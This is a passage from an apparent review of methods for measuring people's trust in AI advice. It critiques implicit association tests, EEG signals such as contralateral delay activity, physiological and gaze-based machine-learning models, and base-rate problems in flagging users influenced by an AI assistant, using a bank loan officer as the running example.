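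General attitudes might still affect how people approach a particular system. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an X-ray screening task. Participants took an IAT about automation and filled in a questionnaire on their propensity to trust machines, then screened images with an automated aid whose errors varied in number and in how obvious they were. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a six-item scale of the propensity to trust machines, with statements such as "For the most part, I distrust machines."

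The IAT and the questionnaire did not correlate significantly. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, each separately predicted trust in the aid, so the IAT provided information beyond the questionnaire. When the aid's errors were obvious, trust was higher mainly among people who scored high on both measures.

Merritt and her coauthors conclude that users may not be able to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. But the experiment measured trust by self-report, so the IAT helped to explain participants' ratings and did not contradict them. The experiment also did not test whether participants were unaware of their attitude toward automation. They may have been aware of it, and the questionnaire would not have shown this because it asked about trusting machines, not liking them.

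More recent experiments by Turel and Kalhan (2023) measured reliance on AI as well as implicit attitudes. They gave IATs to 675 people in one study and 317 in another. They report that people with a stronger implicit bias against AI relied less on its advice, and that this bias mattered less once people had learned how well the AI performed. Two further studies, with 255 and 332 people, tested alternative explanations. *Formation and Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward IS*, a review of information systems research by Bossler, Noeltner and Kroenung, found only 12 papers on implicit attitudes, including this one.

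The pattern fits an earlier result for self-reports. In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, people screened X-ray images with advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person. How much they liked the advisors predicted whose advice they followed, but only in the first half of the task.

For the bank, this suggests that an officer's general attitude toward AI might help predict how she treats the assistant in her first week. After six months, she has seen hundreds of its recommendations, and what she has learned about it probably matters much more than her opinion of AI in general. Even in the first week, the IAT would be worth using only if it predicted her behavior better than asking her what she thinks of AI.

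### How stable the scores are

The IAT's D score compares two pairings, and like other difference scores it tends to be unreliable, which limits how useful one person's score is. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the IAT's average internal consistency at 0.80 and its average test-retest correlation at 0.50. A 2017 study led by Bertram Gawronski retested people after one to two months and found an average correlation of 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for matching self-reports.

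With a retest correlation of 0.50, the higher scorer of any two people has about a 67% chance of scoring higher again, compared with 50% if the two sets of scores were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about 77%. An organization that used the IAT to identify employees biased against AI would often pick different people the following month.

The test's defenders reply that attitudes change. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, argues that attitudes depend on context, and that it is a mistake to judge the IAT as if it measured something fixed, like height. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) also note that criticism of the test's low stability partly assumes that it should measure stable differences between people. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, accept that stability matters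 only for lasting traits. But they add that many questionnaires also measure temporary states, and they know of no evidence that implicit measures do this better.

Real change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because implicit scores are less repeatable than self-reports even over a few minutes. Axt and Roy (2024), in *Moderators of test-retest reliability in implicit and explicit attitudes*, found this when they measured attitudes toward 75 topics twice within a single session, with more than 35,000 people. The repeatability of both measures varied widely between topics and was higher for attitudes that people felt certain about and that mattered to how they saw themselves. Many people in early 2021 probably had no firm opinion about delivery drones, so reliability figures from tests about race or politics may overstate the reliability of tests about AI.

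If this defense is right and a D score reflects a passing state, a single test can't establish that someone has a deep-seated bias against AI, though Fietta and colleagues interpret their D scores that way.

### How well the scores predict behavior

Most evidence on whether the IAT predicts behavior concerns attitudes toward social groups. A 2009 meta-analysis led by Greenwald covered 122 research reports on many topics. On average, IAT scores correlated at 0.27 with behavior and other outcomes, while self-reports correlated at 0.36. In 2013, a team led by Frederick Oswald looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination. It found an average correlation of about 0.15 for the IAT, which would account for 2% of the variation in behavior, and concluded that the test predicted no better than self-report.

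A 2019 meta-analysis led by Benedek Kurdi, covering 217 reports and 36,071 people, found that the IAT and self-report each made a small separate contribution to predicting behavior (standardized coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11). Results varied widely with study design. The IAT's average correlation with behavior was 0.37 in the few studies where the test and the behavior matched closely and the methods were otherwise favorable, but 0.02 in the few with the least favorable methods. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, also examines which conditions determine how strongly each kind of attitude predicts behavior.

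An IAT that compares AI with humans should therefore best predict choices between an AI and a human adviser. The loan officer has only an AI adviser, so a test of attitudes toward AI alone might suit her case better. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng) compared four indirect measures of attitudes, using more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes, and found that a version of the IAT with a single target category predicted best. The outcomes concerned social groups, though, so the same ranking may not hold for AI.

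Researchers also disagree about whether the IAT adds anything to self-report, which is hard to determine because both measures contain error. Suppose there is only one attitude, which correlates at 0.40 with behavior. Suppose also that this attitude accounts for 70% of the variation in a questionnaire and 30% of the variation in an IAT, and the rest is independent noise. The questionnaire alone explains 11.2% of the variation in behavior, and adding the IAT raises this to 11.7%, only because it is a second noisy measure of the same attitude. Yet a study of 2,100 people would have about a 95% chance of finding that the IAT significantly predicts behavior beyond self-report.

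*Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* warns that ordinary regression can seriously overstate how much these tests add to self-report in predicting behavior. It recommends structural equation models, which estimate measurement error separately. In 2025, researchers with opposing views on implicit measures used these models in a joint study of more than 2,100 White Americans. Indirect measures of racial attitudes explained about 2.5% of the variation in laboratory measures of discrimination beyond self-report, but self-report predicted better overall. Feraco reanalyzed the data in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* and questioned the claim that the indirect measures add predictive power.

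In 2021, Ulrich Schimmack argued that much of the variation in IAT scores is random or systematic error. According to a summary on his blog Replication Index, race IAT scores and self-reports correlate highly once researchers correct for this error. Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello disagreed. They had measured several attitudes with many direct and indirect tasks, and a model with two kinds of attitude fitted their data better than a model with one. In *Willful Incompetence* (Replication Index, 2025), Schimmack maintains that similarity between tasks can be enough to produce this pattern.

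In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (Replication Index, 2025), Schimmack applies the same objection to the joint study. The study combined four indirect tasks into one "implicit attitude", but two of them contributed little. The other two were nearly identical IATs, and the published model assumed they had nothing in common except the attitude. Under that assumption, implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at 0.41. One of his alternative models gives 0.74 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.92).

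Both models rest on assumptions that the data can't fully test, so neither correlation settles whether the two kinds of attitude differ. Schimmack's interval still excludes a correlation of 1, so they may differ somewhat. But the objection is reasonable, because two sorting tasks with the same keys and timing will share some quirks. Both sides' results imply that an employer can learn very little from an IAT score about what one person will do.

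*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Some procedures changed implicit scores, but they generally produced trivial changes in behavior, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behavior. Noisy scores make such a link hard to detect, so a weak one may exist. Even so, the result counts against the suggestion by Merritt and colleagues that designers could correct people's trust in automation by changing their implicit attitudes.

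### Whether the attitudes are unconscious

The IAT is an indirect measure, like the length of a pause, but this doesn't show that people are unaware of the attitudes it measures. Gawronski (2019) traces many claims of unawareness to confusing indirect measurement with a lack of awareness.

The most direct way to check whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes is to ask them to predict their own test results. In a 2014 paper led by Adam Hahn, participants predicted their results on IATs about five social groups with surprising accuracy. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other implicit measures and other ways of making the prediction.

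If most people's IAT scores favor the same groups, a participant can predict her own scores well without introspection by guessing the typical pattern. In a dissertation, Goedderz (2023) examined this issue by comparing predictions about social groups with predictions about food, where social norms should matter less. To show that a participant knows her own attitude, researchers would need to find that her predictions match her own scores better than they match other people's scores.

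Fietta and colleagues did not test whether participants were aware of the bias, and a cross-sectional survey of adults can't show that a bias is innate. They could have shown participants the ten images and asked which pairing would be easier. If most had predicted that they would be faster with "AI or bad", the result would no longer look like an unconscious bias, because participants would have known that they preferred people to machines in those jobs, even though nobody had asked them about it.

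### What carries over to pauses and gaze

Corneille and Gawronski say that their case against implicit measures does not extend to every instrument that uses response times. Several of the IAT's problems come from its design. It requires a comparison between AI and humans, and its results depend on which five pictures the researchers chose and on the order of two sorting tasks. A loan officer's pause over a recommendation has none of these problems. It also occurs while she is responding to advice that matters to her decision, whereas the IAT contains no advice.

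Other lessons from the IAT do apply to pauses and gaze, where noise, mismatched questions and shared methods can also mislead researchers. The IAT's cut-offs are a reason for caution in labeling officers "distrustful" when they pause for more than five seconds.

Even a better IAT couldn't measure an AI's influence on a decision. Suppose the officer with a D score of 0.5 takes the test at 9 a.m. By noon, the assistant may have persuaded her to reject six good loans, or she may have ignored all its recommendations. Her 9 a.m. score would be the same either way. Retesting her at noon could show whether her attitude toward AI had changed, but not whether the assistant had changed her decisions.

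## Brain and body signals, and models trained to predict trust

Sensors can record the loan officer while the assistant advises her, whereas an association test takes place before or after the work. An EEG cap registers changes within milliseconds. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, favor such measures because self-reports are subjective and disruptive.

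Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that EEG has no trust component, so researchers use signals of other things, such as memory load or surprise, instead.

### Sweat, heartbeat and skin temperature

Skin and heart measures rest on the assumption that trust lowers stress. This is most plausible when a mistake could hurt someone, as in a self-driving car. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the measures in a calmer setting, the experiment in which 40 people read labeled health information.

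People trusted texts labeled as AI slightly less than texts labeled as a human professional's (3.67 against 3.80 on a 5-point scale). But their heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, was higher with the AI label (p = 0.025), which usually indicates less stress. A researcher who took low stress as a sign of trust would have concluded that people trusted the AI-labeled texts more.

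Skin conductance did not differ significantly between the labels. Skin temperature was higher with the AI label. The paper interprets this as a sign of more stress in one passage and less stress in another. Three of the 18 tests on bodily signals were significant, but none would remain so after correcting for the number of tests. No bodily signal correlated significantly with the trust ratings.

Researchers have also had trouble matching these signals to trust in other studies. Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which ratings, behavior and heart measures hardly agreed. They note that heart measures respond over many seconds and may reflect stress or workload. In a study from the *NeuroIS Retreat 2026 preprint proceedings* (2026), people with more oxytocin, a hormone often associated with social bonding, trusted a humanoid robot less.

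### Leaving part of a memory task to an AI

One brain measure, contralateral delay activity (CDA), has a clearer connection to what people do with an AI. Each half of the brain mainly processes what appears on the opposite side of a person's view, so when someone remembers items from the left side only, electrodes over the two halves record different voltages. CDA is the difference between them. It grows with the number of items held in visual memory, up to a limit of about three or four, and shrinks if the person remembers items from both sides.

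In *Measuring Trust in Artificial Intelligence with the contralateral delay activity (CDA)*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2025) used this signal to test whether people leave part of a memory task to an AI. Participants memorized items on a screen and then judged whether the items had changed. In solo blocks, a cue showed them which side of the screen to remember. In team blocks, they were responsible for one side, and a simple algorithm presented as an AI was responsible for the other. When the test was about the AI's side, the AI proposed an answer that was right 90% of the time, and the participant confirmed or overruled it.

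A participant who left the AI's side entirely to the AI would have the same CDA as when she worked alone. Instead, the CDA was generally smaller in team blocks, so participants were apparently memorizing some of the AI's items too. Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese interpret this as a sign of some distrust. But participants had to confirm or overrule the AI, and without memorizing its side they could only guess whether it was right. Someone who correctly expected one error in ten, and wanted to catch it, would produce the same signal as someone who distrusted the AI.

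In a second experiment, the AI became less accurate after a good start. The CDA fell, which suggests that people memorized more of the AI's side. When the AI recovered, some participants relied on it again and others did not. *Implicit neural measures of trust in artificial intelligence* reports a similar fall and recovery. It also reports that people's choices and response times followed the same changes, though less precisely, so researchers could have seen much of the pattern in logged behavior without using EEG.

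Attention also seems to vary with an AI's reliability. In *Measuring trust in Artificial Intelligence with the N2pc component* (Wiese and Feldmann-Wüstefeld, 2026), people searched for a target on a screen, alone or with an AI. The N2pc, a brief EEG signal of attention to one side, was smaller when the AI was highly competent. A smaller N2pc means that people leave more to the AI, whereas a smaller CDA means that they leave less.

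### Why the most trusting people offloaded least

In the first CDA experiment, the participants who reported the most trust in the AI had the smallest CDA in team blocks. By Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese's interpretation of the signal, these participants left the least work to the AI, but the researchers still conclude that the CDA can serve as an implicit marker of trust.

The people who rated their trust highest may have secretly had doubts, but this interpretation assumes that the CDA measures trust, so the criterion dilemma applies here too.

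Checking the AI's side may instead have led participants to trust the AI. Participants who memorized both sides could see that the AI was usually right, while those who did not memorize its side had less evidence for a high rating. If checking did lead to trust, a small CDA early in the session should predict a later rise in trust.

The signal may also differ between people for reasons unrelated to the AI. The CDA roughly reflects the number of items a person remembers from her own side minus the number she remembers from the AI's side. Someone who remembers three of her own and two of the AI's has a difference of one, as does someone who remembers one of her own and none of the AI's. The drop from each person's solo CDA to her team CDA would be a better measure than the team CDA alone. The correlation could also be due to chance, since the conference abstract gives neither its size nor the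 number of participants.

All of these explanations are consistent with the finding that people leave more work to a more reliable AI. The CDA could therefore be useful for comparing two versions of an AI and still misidentify which users trust it.

The CDA partly reflects the demands of visual attention as well as memory. Chernik, van den Berg and Lundqvist (2026) found this in *Contralateral delay activity during dynamic spatial updates in working memory* by comparing a memory task with a visually identical task that required no memory. The influence of attention is a modest problem for trust research, because attending to the AI's side is also a way of checking it.

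### Agreement, errors and surprise

Other EEG studies measure how people react to an AI's answer. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025, eLife), 34 people judged whether 560 faces were real or AI-generated. An icon showed an AI's classification 300 milliseconds after each judgment. The AI was simulated and agreed with the participant on 75% of trials, regardless of the participant's answer. After every 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100%.

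When the AI disagreed, the EEG showed a negative wave after about 0.3 seconds and then a positive one that lasted until about 0.75 seconds. This sequence is a common response to conflicting or unexpected events. Because disagreement was the rarer outcome, the experiment can't separate a reaction to disagreement from a reaction to surprise. The University of Oldenburg's *What brainwaves reveal about the acceptance of AI decisions* likewise describes brain activity that differs when a self-driving car's choice in a dilemma isn't the one the person would have made.

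A different signal varied with changes in the reliability ratings. It occurred before the AI's answer appeared, so it was not a reaction to that answer. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people drew on confidence in their own judgments when they rated the AI. This is plausible because the AI disagreed exactly seven times in every block of 28 faces, so people had little reason to change their ratings.

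In an illustrative analysis of one electrode at one moment, the signal rose with the ratings in 25 people and fell in nine. Some of those nine results may be noise, but if any are real, the same change in the signal would indicate that one person's trust is growing and another's is shrinking.

In comments eLife published alongside the paper by Roeder and colleagues, reviewers questioned whether the task measured trust at all. They pointed out that participants were right about half the time, as if they were guessing, and that the study didn't compare AI advice with advice from any other source. The researchers replied that they had chosen faces that people can't tell apart, and that interviews suggested participants took the task seriously.

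Stites and colleagues separated errors from surprise more clearly. They used a modified flanker task in which 24 people watched a simulated machine-learning model identify letters. The screen showed an S or an H, followed by the model's answer, so people could see whether it was right. The model was 90% accurate in some blocks and 60% in others. Participants rated their trust after each block, and they rated the more accurate model higher.

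A positive wave about 0.2 seconds after the model's answer was larger for errors than for correct answers, however accurate the model usually was. A later wave, at 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, was larger for errors by the model that was 90% accurate, where errors were rare, so it reflected surprising errors rather than errors in general.

Stites and colleagues then calculated 12 correlations between the EEG signals and trust ratings, and reported one as significant. In one of the 60% blocks, people with a larger late wave trusted the model less (r = −0.49). They reported a corrected p-value of 0.032, but an ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.016 before correction. Correcting for the four tests on that signal raises this to 0.064, and correcting for all 12 raises it to 0.19.

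Even if the correlation is real, its direction poses the same problem as with the CDA. Making the model more accurate raised trust and enlarged the late wave, but people with larger waves reported less trust. A researcher therefore could not tell from one person's large wave whether that person's trust was high or low.

| Signal | What it followed |
|---|---|
| CDA (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese) | How much of the AI's side people memorized |
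| Waves after the AI's answer (Roeder and colleagues) | Disagreement, which was also unexpected |
| Activity before the AI's answer (Roeder and colleagues) | Changes in reliability ratings, perhaps through people's confidence in themselves |
| Early positive wave (Stites and colleagues) | Errors by the model |
| Late positive wave (Stites and colleagues) | Surprising errors |

The best evidence for using EEG to measure trust is that brain responses to unreliable systems look similar across experiments. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, found that all the EEG studies that varied reliability reported more activity near the front and middle of the scalp when trust was lower. But an unreliable system also makes more errors for people to notice, so this consistency doesn't show that the activity measures trust.

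### Models trained on several signals

A combination of signals might identify trust even if no single signal does. Researchers can train a machine-learning model on dozens of measurements to find the pattern that best predicts an outcome. The model's accuracy means little without the base rate, which determines how often a model would be right if it always guessed the more common answer. Readers also need to know whether the researchers tested the model on new people. If the same person's data appear in both training and testing, the model can learn that person's habits, such as how fast she reads, and seem more general than it is.

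Sun, Ma and colleagues trained each model on all participants but one and tested it on the person left out, doing this for each participant in turn. The models predicted whether a trust rating was above or below the median, so guessing should be right about half the time, although they do not report the exact split. The best model reached 73% accuracy.

That figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the highest result from 20 combinations of models and signals, which ranged from 51% to 73%. The best model used only gaze data, and adding heart, skin conductance and temperature data gave at most 72%. The eye tracker also recorded looks at the rating scale, and people who looked at it more often gave lower ratings. A model that used those looks would have based its predictions partly on how people behaved while filling in the questionnaire.

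Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, used the same method of leaving out one person at a time. Their 54 participants judged 12 factual claims, some without AI and others with correct or incorrect AI advice. The models predicted self-reported mental load, self-reported confidence and whether the person's decision was correct, none of which is a measure of trust.

Most of the gaze models predicted whether decisions were correct with about 79% accuracy. Always guessing "correct" would be equally accurate, because participants were right about 79% of the time. The paper treats the models' accuracy as evidence that gaze carries robust information, but a better measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct decision than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the gaze models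 scored between 0.49 and 0.62.

Gaze data predicted load and confidence a little better, with AUCs of up to 0.69 and 0.67. Adding what people had reported beforehand, such as their experience with AI and their general trust in technology, gave the clearest improvement and raised the best AUC for load to 0.79.

Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, predicted disagreement with an AI. They showed 30 people 154 photographs with captions supposedly written by a machine-learning model. Half of the captions contained one wrong word. Participants clicked "agree" or "disagree" while an eye tracker and a camera recorded them. The researchers predicted this click, which is a self-report about the caption, not a rating of trust.

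Selim and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of agreements and the percentage of disagreements that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Gaze models reached 57% for people not in the training data and 68% when the researchers trained a separate model for each person. The 68% figure followed an exploratory search for the most useful gaze features and time windows, so it needs confirmation with new data. Models that used only facial data did no better than chance.

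| Study | What the model predicted | Self-report? | Best gaze-only result for new people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Ma and colleagues | Trust rating above or below the median | Yes | 73% | About 50% |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | High or low mental load | Yes | 66% | About 62% |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | High or low confidence | Yes | 67% | About 65% |
| Sun, Wei and colleagues | Correct or incorrect decision | No | 79% | About 79% |
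| Selim and colleagues | Agreement or disagreement with a caption | Yes | 57% (balanced) | 50% |

The guessing rates for load and confidence are estimates based on the published scores. They exceed 50% because the researchers also counted ratings equal to the median as high.

Researchers who train EEG models also have to choose what to predict. The predictions in *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception* correlated at 0.63 with self-reported trust. The models were only moderately successful at identifying people who trusted the AI too much, too little or appropriately. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 53% to 55%. An employer would probably care more about those categories than about self-reported trust.

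A model trained on trust ratings might replace a questionnaire where asking is impractical. But researchers can't show that it detects trust people fail to report, because training treats every difference between its prediction and the rating as an error. To build a model that detects the AI's influence on people, they would have to train it on a measure of that influence, such as scores from an experiment in which they secretly shift the AI's advice.

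### From accuracy to individual diagnosis

Suppose researchers had built such a detector, and it had a sensitivity and a specificity of 73%. Sensitivity is the share of influenced people it flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced people it correctly leaves alone. If an assistant influences 10% of 1,000 users, the result is:

| | Influenced | Not influenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 243 | 316 |
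| Not flagged | 27 | 657 | 684 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 73 of the 316 flagged users, or about 23%, were influenced. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many uninfluenced users as influenced ones. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 92% for half of the flags to be correct.

If the detector's errors were independent, testing everyone twice would help, and about 45% of the users flagged both times would actually be influenced. In practice, a user wrongly flagged because she reads slowly will probably read slowly on the second test too.

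The same detector is more useful for comparing groups, because researchers can allow for its known error rates:

share flagged = 0.27 + 0.46 × share influenced

If one version of the assistant influences 10% of users and another influences 20%, the detector will flag about 31.6% and 36.2% of their users. Dividing the difference of 4.6 percentage points by 0.46 recovers the true difference of 10 points, even though nobody knows which users were influenced. Because of the detector's errors, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,660 people per group, compared with about 200 if researchers could identify influence perfectly.

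The calculation also assumes that the detector has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose the second version influences no more people than the first, but its longer answers change how people read and raise the false-alarm rate from 27% to 32%. The detector would then flag 36.1% of its users, and the bank would wrongly conclude that influence had almost doubled. To avoid this mistake, the bank would have to measure the detector's error rates separately for each version.
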